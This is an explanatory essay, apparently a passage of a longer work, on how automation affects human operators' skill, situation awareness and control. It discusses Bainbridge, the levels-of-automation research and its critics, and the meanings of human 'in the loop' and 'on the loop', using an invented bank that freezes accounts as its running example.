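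Operators lose manual skill when automation leaves them little practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few adjustments, and the output changes smoothly. A beginner overshoots, and the output swings around the target. An expert who has only watched the process for a long time may control it like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether a swing comes from a fault or from her own clumsy correction. She usually takes over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than routine control.

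Operators also lose their knowledge of the plant when they rarely control it themselves. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would never acquire those skills.

An operator also has to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they formed predictions and provisional decisions, which were more useful than the raw readings. Someone who has to take over in seconds starts without them. Later researchers called this kind of knowledge situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it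 and projecting what will happen next.

Automation can make a developing fault harder to see, because a controller that compensates for the fault keeps the readings normal until it no longer can. Kaber and Endsley gave the example of a Boeing 747 whose autopilot used the rudder to counteract a gradual engine failure. The pilot did not know about the failure until the autopilot could no longer counteract it. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

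Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cited studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, in which even highly motivated people could not attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happened. The usual remedy is an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

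Bainbridge's more basic objection was that the monitor had "an impossible task". If a computer makes decisions faster than a person, using more information and more exact criteria, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The monitor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, yet the plant may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for those decisions.

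Her remedies depended on how quickly a failure develops. She thought the plant should shut down automatically where a shutdown is cheap and simple. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. For slower failures, operators could keep their skills by controlling the process by hand briefly in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. If they had to check the details of the computer's decisions, the computer would have to use a method and speed they could follow, even if this was less efficient. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

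### Complacency and passive processing

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and did not test it herself. One of the first experiments to test it examined complacency, the tendency to check automation too little because it seems to be working. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

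The researchers varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants it stayed constant at a high or low level, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. This suggests that people stop checking a machine when its behaviour seems settled, even if its record is poor.

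When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. They did better than expected from the vigilance studies, at least within half-hour sessions. This suggests that competition for attention is a cause of complacency. People with other work to do take time from whatever seems to need them least, which is often sensible until the automation fails.

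In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) considered two possible causes of low awareness besides too little checking: automation may change the feedback operators get, and operators may process information passively. A passive operator follows somebody else's reasoning and decides whether to accept it, instead of working out what to do. In their experiment, an expert system helped people with a navigation task and then failed. Participants with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness also depended on how much control participants had kept, and Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was its most likely cause.

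A later flight experiment also suggests that it helps to leave a decision to the human. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with partial and full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot made the final decision to release a weapon. Participants responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and their tracking error was lower under both than under manual control.

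### Intermediate levels of automation

If people lose awareness because they have too little to do, a designer could leave them more of the work. Endsley and Kaber devised their ten levels partly to find out which part to leave. Kaber and Endsley tested all ten with 30 university students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes of different sizes that moved towards the centre of a screen. Students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and incurred penalties for boxes that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

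Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for one minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked the student what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

While the automation worked, students benefited most from help with carrying out actions. They handled considerably more boxes at level 2 (action support) and level 3 (batch processing) than under manual control, and more than at levels where the computer also helped with strategy or selection. They did worse when they and the computer generated options jointly. Whether the student, the computer or both selected an option made no significant difference. However, manual control was clearly the worst at keeping boxes from reaching the centre.

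*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which seems to describe the same experiment, adds the results for failures. Automating implementation, which had helped most in normal running, harmed recovery when the automation failed. Automating the selection of options lowered the students' workload and raised their situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. This conflicts with the idea that people always lose awareness when a machine chooses for them. Perhaps students who no longer had to choose had more time to look at the screen.

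Another way to keep people involved is to give them the whole task for part of the time, as Bainbridge suggested. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation, tested a version of this with 30 participants who did a similar control task while watching a gauge. Five levels of automation were active for 0, 20, 40, 60 or 100 per cent of the time. The proportion of time had little effect on awareness or performance in the main task compared with the level, but it strongly affected workload and performance on the gauge. These results don't refute Bainbridge's suggestion, because she was concerned with skills that fade over a working life, and such an experiment gives them little time to fade.

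### Degree of automation and the 2014 meta-analysis

The experiments are hard to compare because some change the level of automation within one stage and others extend automation to another stage. Researchers therefore use a combined measure, the degree of automation, which rises when the level goes up or a later stage is automated. The bank raises the degree when it switches from approval to veto, because the level at the decision stage goes up, and also when it adds proposed freezes to a screen that showed only fraud scores.

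Some pairs of designs can't be ranked on this measure. Suppose one design calculates a detailed fraud score but leaves the choice to the reviewer, while another calculates no score but suggests a response from a simple rule. The first automates more of an earlier stage, while the second automates more of a later one. There is no common unit for comparing automation at different stages, so nobody can say which design is more automated.

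A higher degree of automation is expected to improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but lead to worse performance when it fails. This is nicknamed "the lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) describe their 2014 test of this effect, a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier results) of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

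Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used rankings instead. It ranked the designs in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, and compared the rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Without ties, the formula is

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Three designs make three pairs. If performance improves with automation in all three pairs, *τ* is 1. If it worsens with automation in one pair, *τ* is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Designs counted as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Tau measures how consistently a result rises or falls with automation, but not by how much.

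| Measure | Experiments | Average *τ* | Results of individual experiments as automation rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 1 worse, 3 no relation |
| Performance by hand after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 4 not worse |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 2 higher, 4 no relation |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 2 higher, 4 no relation |

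The evidence is firmest for the benefit to routine performance and much weaker for workload and awareness. The average for workload fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level, and the average for awareness just reached it, in tests that looked for an effect only in the expected direction.

The meta-analysis also suggested that the most important step is from automation that only analyses information to automation that also selects or carries out an action. In the six experiments whose designs spanned this step, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, both stronger than in the full set. The researchers therefore placed a critical boundary between the second and third stages of the four-stage model. They attributed it to the generation effect, in which people remember better what they have produced themselves.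 An operator who chooses an action has to think about the state of the system, and that knowledge helps her when the automation fails, but she may never acquire it if the machine chooses.

This explanation fits Endsley and Kiris's findings on passive processing, but the figure of −0.90 rests on limited evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and both came from one research group, whose members also worked on the meta-analysis. The researchers looked for the boundary after seeing the main results, so it is better treated as a promising hypothesis than as an established threshold.

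The meta-analysis also did not find a safe middle level. Its combined results suggested that each increase in the degree of automation brings some further risk, whereas Endsley and Kiris had favoured intermediate automation. The resulting advice was that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if manual recovery is a serious concern.

### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

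Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts in realistic simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system by hand and with three degrees of automation provided by a computerised procedure system. Their situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning found neither the expected reduction in workload nor the expected harm to performance after a failure, and they concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

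Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment, which had not originally been planned as a test of the model, was not a proper test of it. Their most important objection was that the simulated fault was in the plant, where a valve failed to close, while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as a procedure system that stops or suggests the wrong step. Similarly, watching a driver cope with a closed road while her satellite navigation works does not show how she would manage without it. Wickens and colleagues thought more automation might well help a crew deal with a plant fault, as long as the automation kept working.

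They also objected that the experiment measured awareness by asking crews how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. With eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real effect. When the crews rated their own out-of-the-loop problems, their ratings followed the pattern the model predicts.

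These objections weaken the experiment as a refutation, but they aren't evidence that the lumberjack effect occurs among experts. Wickens and colleagues accepted this and called the effect's application to real workplaces an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning argue more broadly that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so data from simple tasks may not predict performance in complex ones. If they are right, a larger meta-analysis of student experiments would not settle whether the effect occurs among experts.

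Another nuclear study, by Tao, compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. With high automation, operators performed well and had a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness fell. These results agree with the lumberjack model and contradict Jamieson and Skraaning on awareness, but they don't show what happens when the procedure system itself fails. This matters in practice because nuclear plants increasingly use computer-based procedures and automation, as Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*.

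Even Wickens had argued that the trade-off was avoidable. In his contribution to *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013), by Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, he cited work from 2010 in which he and others found that more automation improved routine performance without necessarily harming the response to failures. He suggested that clear displays and training for unexpected events might explain such results. The 2014 meta-analysis found no benefit from better displays, but it had too few experiments to rule one out. Bainbridge had pointed out that operators may learn less about a process if the display is so clear that they take it in without thinking.

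### From control tasks to the bank's cases

Most of these experiments involve a process that keeps changing and automation that fails at a definite moment. A bank reviewer, by contrast, handles separate cases. She can pause over one account without the next one going wrong in the meantime, and the file may contain all the information she needs. She therefore depends less than a plant operator on having followed events over the previous half hour.

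The closest equivalent to a laboratory failure is a day when the fraud system stops working. Reviewers would have to find suspicious accounts from the transactions alone. If they had spent two years approving or rejecting proposed freezes, they might do this badly, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. The 2014 results on recovery by hand are relevant to such a day, but the bank can't use them to estimate how many thefts it would miss, since tau does not measure the size of an effect.

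The system's ordinary mistakes are a different problem. In the invented example, 50 of the 1,000 freezes it proposes each day are wrong, so a reviewer who examines ten an hour will meet a wrong one about every two hours. She has to notice the mistake without being asked to take over, while everything else works normally. The complacency experiment comes closer to this situation than the recovery studies do, because its participants also had to catch an automatic detector's occasional errors. It suggests that the bank should worry more about a reviewer who also has to answer customers' calls than about one who only reviews freezes. Experiments that compare approval with veto test the reviewer's task more directly.

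The findings on passive processing probably also apply to casework, since a reviewer can accept a proposed freeze without forming her own view. But the critical boundary is harder to locate at the bank than in a cockpit, because which stage a red flag belongs to depends on how reviewers use it. If the generation effect explains the boundary, the bank should ask whether reviewers work out their own answers, regardless of how the system's output is labelled.

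The bank could easily arrange a version of Bainbridge's manual shift. For part of each day, reviewers could examine accounts without seeing the score or the proposal, and the bank could compare their decisions with the computer's. This would give reviewers practice and avoid the risk that comes with planting false proposals to keep them alert. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a computer if somebody artificially raises its failure rate.

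Practice also requires feedback, and casework often provides less of it than a control task. A student who misses a box sees it reach the centre of the screen. But if a reviewer approves a wrongful freeze and another employee lifts it after the customer complains a week later, the reviewer may never learn of her mistake unless the bank tells her the outcome.

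## Whether a single scale can describe human control

The studies of skill and awareness rank designs from less to more automated, then examine how people fare as automation increases. Some researchers reject this ranking. They argue that it makes automation and human control look like opposites, divides up work that people and machines do together, and is of little use to designers.

### Whether more automation means less control

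Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the single line that runs from human control at one end to computer automation at the other. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, admitted that his own textbook had repeated the idea. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. On a single line, a designer can add automation only by giving up human control.
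2. Some successful devices have a lot of both.
3. A single line therefore misdescribes those devices, and may discourage designers from trying to build more of them.

He proposed two axes instead, one for automation and one for human control. A phone camera is high on both. It sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, while the user frames the picture and decides when to take it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can touch the screen to move the focus.

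Shneiderman also used the axes to compare four pumps that give pain relief to hospital patients:

| Automation | Human control | How the pump works |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals |
| High | Low | Chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
| Low | High | Delivers a dose when the patient squeezes a trigger, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes and a limit on the total |
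| High | High | Responds to the trigger, but uses sensors and machine learning to choose the dose |

The two axes are independent if a designer can change one without changing the other. The last two pumps suggest that this is only partly possible. The patient largely controls how much of the drug she receives from the simpler trigger pump. With the more automated pump, she still decides when to ask for a dose, but the machine chooses its size. Shneiderman rates her control as high in both cases, although she has less control over the dose size with the second pump. That pump can rate high on both axes because the patient and the machine control different things.

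The first premise is not quite right even on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which covers only one decision. The computer does more and more from level 1 to level 5, but the human keeps the final say. From level 6 upwards, more automation does mean less human control, and a better screen would not give the invented bank's reviewer control over cases she has no time to open.

Shneiderman accepted that some devices need high automation and low human control, such as an airbag, which has to inflate before anybody could approve it. He also thought people could have too much control. Aircraft, for example, have a mechanism that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor shows that the plane is on the ground. His example of too much automation was the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers left an automatic flight-control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it.

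Shneiderman's corner for low human control and low automation contains clocks, mousetraps and land mines. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a land mine would be at level 10, since it explodes without anyone's approval. Shneiderman's automation axis therefore seems to measure how sophisticated a machine is, while the ten levels mainly rank its authority. Because sophistication and authority can vary separately, his axes look more independent than they would if both measured authority. He acknowledged that researchers still had to develop objective measures for both axes, and until they do, a designer who places a pump in the top corner is relying on her own judgement.

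### Levels as a plan for military machines

A related criticism came from people who had watched organisations use levels as a development plan. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force advising the American defence secretary on uncrewed vehicles found that the armed services were spending considerable time and money on defining levels of autonomy, and recommended that they stop.

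The task force reasoned that a mission consists of many functions, some of which run at the same time, and that people and computers can divide each one differently. An uncrewed aircraft might follow its route automatically while a person controls its camera, so the aircraft is at more than one level at once. The division of work also changes between take-off, the main part of the mission and landing. A plan to move the whole aircraft up a level therefore has no clear meaning. The task force added that such plans made engineers concentrate on what the computer could do and neglect the displays and tools that people needed to work with it.

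The task force blamed this approach for brittle designs, which work well in expected conditions but need extra people when conditions change. It reported that supporting a single combat air patrol with uncrewed aircraft commonly took 170 people. The extra data from one aircraft, the Predator, required 30 per cent more analysts, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on the ground. An aircraft without a pilot on board can therefore still need a large staff, but these figures don't establish that thinking in levels caused the problem, because demand had also risen, from an expected 20 continuous patrols to 85.

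The proposed replacement was a set of three views of a design. The first covers the people involved, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, and the second covers the phases of the mission. The third covers trade-offs, such as the one between performing very well in expected conditions and adapting to surprises. This framework gives designers better questions than a single level does, but it is a checklist with no rule for weighing the answers.

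Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, supported the task force and went further by distinguishing two meanings of "autonomy". A machine is self-sufficient if it can do a task without help, and self-directed if it is free from outside control. Early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed because NASA, fearing an expensive failure, had a large team of engineers manage them closely. A machine with more freedom than its abilities justify has the opposite problem. A single level of autonomy can't show either mismatch.

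They also attacked the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. A household robot may do the cleaning, but its owner has to set its goals and check its progress. Even when automation saves effort, organisations tend to use the saving to demand more work, a tendency that David Woods and Erik Hollnagel called the law of stretched systems. If a better screen halved the six minutes the bank's reviewer needs for each case, the bank might lower its threshold and send her twice as many cases.

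A defender of levels can accept much of this criticism. Parasuraman and colleagues had already given each stage its own level, and Endsley allows a task's level to change over time. A table of levels for each function in each phase would answer the complaint that a mission has no single level. But it would still divide the work between the person and the machine without describing how each depends on the other.

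### Planning a robot's footsteps

Johnson and colleagues proposed a way of describing this dependence in 2011. In coactive design, the designer starts by listing what people and machines each do and what they need from each other. Some needs are strict, as when a computer cannot act without approval. Others are optional but useful, such as a warning that a job is running late. Johnson and colleagues thought supporting the optional needs distinguished great teams from good ones.

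Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich later organised the approach around three properties. Observability means each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and of the task. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to rely on them. Directability means each can influence what the other does.

Their example was a walking robot that plans where to put its feet. Suppose the robot has to cross broken concrete, and its software proposes a dozen steps. A remote operator has to approve the plan before the robot moves, so this is level 5. If her screen shows only a message that the plan is ready and a button to approve it, she can't know that the sixth step lands on a loose slab.

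A different screen shows the planned footprints on a picture of the ground. The operator can see what the robot has detected and where it will step, and she can drag the sixth footprint to firmer ground. The software then checks that the robot can reach the new position without falling, and plans the remaining steps again. An analysis of what the two need from each other might begin like this:

| Part of the job | What the operator needs from the robot | What the robot needs from the operator |
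|---|---|---|
| Choosing a destination | Its position and condition | A destination and any areas to avoid |
| Planning the steps | The footprints, before it moves | Knowledge of surfaces that its sensors misjudge |
| Changing a step | A warning if the new position is out of reach | The corrected footprint |
| Walking | Its progress and any slips | An order to stop if conditions change |

Both screens leave the arrangement at level 5, because the robot waits for the operator's approval either way, but the second gives her far more influence over where the robot steps. It would also be hard to say who planned the route, since she recognised the loose slab and the software worked out how to keep the robot upright. The bank could make a similar change by letting its reviewer see the reasons for a proposed freeze and replace it with a hold on one payment.

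The analysis can also show what the human loses when a designer automates a step. Johnson and colleagues considered a computer that no longer waits for the human's request before selecting an option. The change may save time, but the human loses a chance to direct the computer and no longer sees the options it rejected.

Shneiderman disagreed with the language Bradshaw and colleagues used. He held that computers should support what people do and are not teammates or "co-active partners". His practical advice was similar to theirs, however. He recommended a continuous display of whatever the user is working on, reversible actions and feedback after each action. Bradshaw and colleagues also held that only people can be responsible for the consequences. The disagreement matters more for designers' goals, because Bradshaw and colleagues wanted machines to gain freedom as they became more capable,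 whereas Shneiderman wanted human control to stay high as automation increased.

A level of automation contains information that observability, predictability and directability do not. A robot that starts walking ten seconds after it displays its plan could show the same footprints on the same screen. The operator could see, predict and change everything, but the robot would still step on to the slab if she looked away. A designer who specified only these three properties might leave whoever wrote the software to decide what the robot does if the operator does nothing.

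### Prediction and design guidance

Even an accurate description may be of little use to an engineer choosing between designs. To choose by level, she needs to know how people will perform at each one, and different experiments have produced conflicting evidence about this. Critics conclude that she can't use levels to decide what to build.

David Kaber, who had helped devise one of the ten-level lists, raised this problem himself in the opening article of a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, whose contributions appeared in 2017 and 2018. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he noted several criticisms, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the results and that they address the wrong design question. He also doubted that models based on how people process information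 describe what operators do in complex systems.

Kaber wanted to keep levels of automation because he found them handy and saw no suitable replacement. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he wanted more descriptive levels, each with an account of people's performance, workload and awareness in normal and abnormal conditions. For the bank, the description of level 6 would have to include how many wrongful freezes a reviewer stops in the time allowed and how she copes when the system fails. The bank could collect this information from its own staff, but it might not apply to another bank with different cases and less time to review them.

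Wickens preferred to simplify and elaborate the existing model. In Kaber's summary of this reply, the degree of automation emerges from the stages and levels together, and the revised model has to account for sudden changes in how people respond from one level to the next. The critical boundary proposed in the 2014 meta-analysis would be one such change. If this boundary is real, designers can use it to predict where trouble will occur, but not how much trouble to expect.

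Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, rejected both repairs. They picked out the four experiments in the meta-analysis whose participants were not students. As automation increased, routine performance got worse in one experiment, improved in another and showed no relation in the other two. One of those two tested working air traffic controllers, whose workload, awareness and performance after a failure also showed no relation to automation. Four experiments are too few to show that automation makes no difference to experts, but a control room designer could hardly base a prediction on them.

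Jamieson and Skraaning also cited an American aviation working group, which found that several airlines had written rigid levels of automation into their policies for pilots and later dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, which do not form a single order. The airlines revised their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning also described a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, where a speaker asked whether anybody present found levels useful and nobody said yes. This anecdote is weaker evidence than the experience of the airlines, which had used levels in daily operation.

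When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on designs for highly automated nuclear plants, they had questions that research on levels of automation did not address. One was whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or with one that represents them all. Another was whether one crew member should communicate with an agent privately or the whole crew should hear. The choice might affect whether anybody notices a mistake, even though either arrangement could have the same level of automation.

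Sheridan doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing work between people and automation. He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. Kaber later recommended using the original kind of levels at the concept stage, to identify feasible ways of dividing the work, and suggested adding coactive design and other methods as engineers worked out the details and tested prototypes. This is a reasonable use of a list meant to show which designs were possible, but it leaves most of the difficult choices to the other methods.

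### Authority over one decision

Levels remain useful as shorthand for who has authority over one decision. If the bank describes its freezes as level 6, a reader who knows the scale can tell who selects the freeze, who can stop it and what happens if nobody does. The bank's assurance that a human is involved doesn't tell the reader any of this. An auditor could also check the level 6 claim by leaving a test case unanswered. The description works only if the bank names the decision it covers.

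The level number does not measure how safe the arrangement is. When the bank has too few reviewers, level 5 may be better or worse than level 6, depending on how much thieves would take from the open accounts and how much harm the wrongful freezes would do. The scale measures neither.

A higher level also does not mean a more advanced machine. An airbag inflates without anyone's approval, so it is at level 10 for that decision. A surgical robot that helps a surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs is near the bottom of the scale if the surgeon decides on every cut.

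## In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are easier to remember than ten levels of automation, but people disagree about what they mean, partly because "loop" means something different in engineering than in ordinary speech.

### From control loops to weapons

In engineering, the loop is a control loop. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a drawing by Sheridan and co-authors that may be one of the earliest to show a person in such a loop. In the drawing, the machine has its own loop, and a longer loop runs from the machine through a human operator and back.

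In ordinary speech, someone who asks to be kept in the loop wants information and doesn't normally expect to act on it. "Out of the loop" can therefore mean a lack of power or of awareness. Wilson and colleagues point out that Endsley and Kiris were mainly concerned with awareness.

A person can have either power or awareness without the other. At level 7, the bank's reviewer receives a notice of every freeze but cannot prevent any. If she works alone under a veto arrangement, she can stop any of the 1,000 freezes but knows nothing about the 900 she never opens. In the rest of this section, "out of the loop" means that no human has the power to affect the individual decision before it takes effect.

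Wilson and colleagues would prefer to drop the loop metaphor for most decision systems. A robot's movements change what its sensors measure next, which forms a loop. A system that decides on loans draws on data from many sources, and its decisions do not routinely feed back into them. They make an exception for systems that learn from people's corrections, but add that such loops exist to train the system, not to oversee it. They also suspect that companies mention a human in the loop to make products sound safe, which they call humanwashing. They are right that the metaphor fits casework badly, but even when a system has no loop, a customer can still ask whether it could have frozen her account without a human act.

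The American armed forces were using the phrase by 2003, when a Joint Forces Command study of uncrewed systems had the subtitle "Taking the Human Out of the Loop". Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, cite the study as one sign that militaries would eventually let weapons choose targets without human approval. They expected this because remotely operated aircraft need large crews, an enemy can jam the link to the operator, and people may be too slow for future combat.

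An operator "on the loop" supervises instead of steering, but speakers have not always distinguished this phrase from "out of the loop". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, an American colonel, Brandon Baker, uses both phrases for a single change. He wanted to take the pilot "out of the loop" of flying one aircraft and put him "on the loop", in charge of a fleet of small aircraft that largely fly themselves. Humans would still decide on airstrikes, so they would be on the loop for flying and in the loop for attacking.

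Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), published with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and gave the three phrases definitions that became a reference point in the debate. Schmitt and Thurnher, who opposed the ban, matched them to the Pentagon's terms:

| Position of the human | Human Rights Watch's definition of the weapon | Pentagon term | Example from Schmitt and Thurnher |
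|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Can select targets and deliver force only with a human command | Semi-autonomous | A missile that locks on to a target the pilot has identified |
| On the loop | Can select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override it | Human-supervised autonomous | The Patriot missile-defence system |
| Out of the loop | Can select targets and deliver force without any human input or interaction | Fully autonomous | No lethal American weapon in 2013 |

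Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human on the loop supervised it so little that they were effectively out of the loop. This makes sense for a campaign to protect civilians, since an override doesn't protect anyone if nobody has time to use it. Thurnher had himself written that oversight would be ineffective if the operator merely rubber-stamped attacks. But this criterion makes the classification depend on how well the operator supervises the weapon as well as on how the controls are arranged. Two inspectors could therefore agree on everything an operator is able to do and still classify the weapon differently, because they disagree about how much supervision is enough.

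The definitions also describe what a weapon can do, which may differ from how its crew uses it. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, can run automatically on programmed settings but also lets an operator intervene. The phrases therefore describe a particular mode of use better than the weapon itself.

### Anyone involved in a particular decision

The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use a much broader definition in *Humans in the Loop*. They define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm. This includes a doctor who chooses whether to consult a diagnostic program, a lawyer who changes the settings of a document search while it is running, and a commander who rejects a recommended target. People whom others would place on the loop also count as in the loop, because they can intervene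 in an individual decision.

Crootof and colleagues' definition doesn't require the human to be effective, so a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is still in the loop. Some other legal scholars require the human's influence to be meaningful. Crootof and colleagues left this requirement out on purpose because they wanted to study laws that put people into automated processes, often without making sure that those people can do their jobs.

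They nevertheless call their definition narrow, because it covers only people involved in a particular decision and leaves out those who designed the system, chose its training data or set its thresholds. They adopted it because it matches how lawmakers tend to think, and they consider it misleading for the same reason.

For the invented bank, the definition separates a process with some human involvement from one with none. But a reviewer who must approve each freeze and a reviewer who may veto it are both "in the loop", so a customer can't tell from the phrase whether a freeze will go ahead when the reviewer is away.

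### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their definitions on this difference, focusing on what causes an output rather than on the human's position. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective output without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces an output by default but she can prevent, change or override it, or change the process itself. They compare a person in the loop to a gate and one on the loop to a switch.

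The definitions can be put more formally. Let *C* be the set of all courses a process *P* could take, and let *D* be the courses it takes when nobody outside it intervenes. Then, for a human *H*:

- *H* is in the loop of *P* if every course in *C* that produces an effective output includes a contribution by *H*.
- *H* is on the loop of *P* if every course in *D* produces an effective output, and some course in *C* includes an intervention by *H* that prevents or changes the output, or changes *P*.

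The word "effective" matters when a person has to sign off on a computer's recommendation. The computer may finish the recommendation before anyone looks at it, but the person is still a gate if it has no effect until she signs. Baum and Laux place the break between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale, where the human goes from approving the computer's decisions to being able to veto them. On the scale, this is one more step, but Baum and Laux see it as a change in the kind of role the human has.

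Anyone applying the definitions first has to name the output, which at the bank is the freeze. When the reviewer must approve each freeze, she is in the loop for all of them, but an account can stay open without her review. If the system fails to flag an account that a thief is emptying, she never sees it.

Baum and Laux also distinguish a person's role in the process from her role in a single outcome. The reviewer with a veto is on the loop of the process. When she stops a freeze, however, that outcome depends on her just as it would if her approval were required, so the two jobs can feel the same when she intervenes. If she examines a pending freeze and lets it go ahead, she makes no causal difference to it, but her attention is still valuable because she would have stopped the freeze if she had found it to be wrong.

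### Acting before, during and after

A person on the loop can act at different times. Baum and Laux distinguish three forms, with bank examples added here:

| Form | When the person acts | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | While the system runs, before the individual output takes effect | A reviewer stops a pending freeze |
| Asynchronous | At intervals, after outputs have taken effect | An auditor reads the week's records and has the threshold raised |
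| Anticipatory | Before the system handles the cases | Managers forbid automatic freezes of accounts that receive wages |

In the synchronous and asynchronous forms, a person reacts to what the system has done or is about to do, while in the anticipatory form she limits what it may do. Almost any design choice limits a system in some way, so Baum and Laux also require that the person be shaping a live process for a specific setting and be able to revise the limits after seeing how the system behaves. They expect this form to matter most for AI agents that act too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone to follow.

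One person can hold several of these positions. In one example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, so she is in the loop for lane changes. The car picks its own route unless she overrides it, so she is on the loop for routing. It brakes in an emergency faster than she could react, but she has anticipatory control over the brakes if she can adjust their sensitivity beforehand.

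Only the synchronous form lets a person change an individual decision before it takes effect. If the auditor has the threshold raised on Friday, that doesn't help a customer whose account froze on Tuesday. Telling that customer that a human was on the loop would be true in Baum and Laux's terms but misleading. It is clearer to say that the auditor is on the loop for the process while the individual freeze is out of the loop, and to reserve the unqualified "on the loop" for the synchronous form.

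One of their examples does not fit the definitions well. They describe decisions that an organisation releases only after a batch review as synchronous control with a delay. But if no decision can be released until somebody has reviewed the batch, the reviewer is in the loop. The example fits the on-the-loop category only if the batch goes out at a fixed time whether or not anyone has looked at it.

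### Hard cases

Suppose the bank's screen has a button marked "approve", and the system treats any proposal as approved if nobody answers within an hour. Despite the label, the reviewer has only a veto, because the account freezes if nobody acts. With one reviewer on duty, the system approves 900 of the day's 1,000 proposals itself. If the bank's records show all 1,000 as "approved", an auditor who reads only the records will conclude that a human was in the loop for every freeze.

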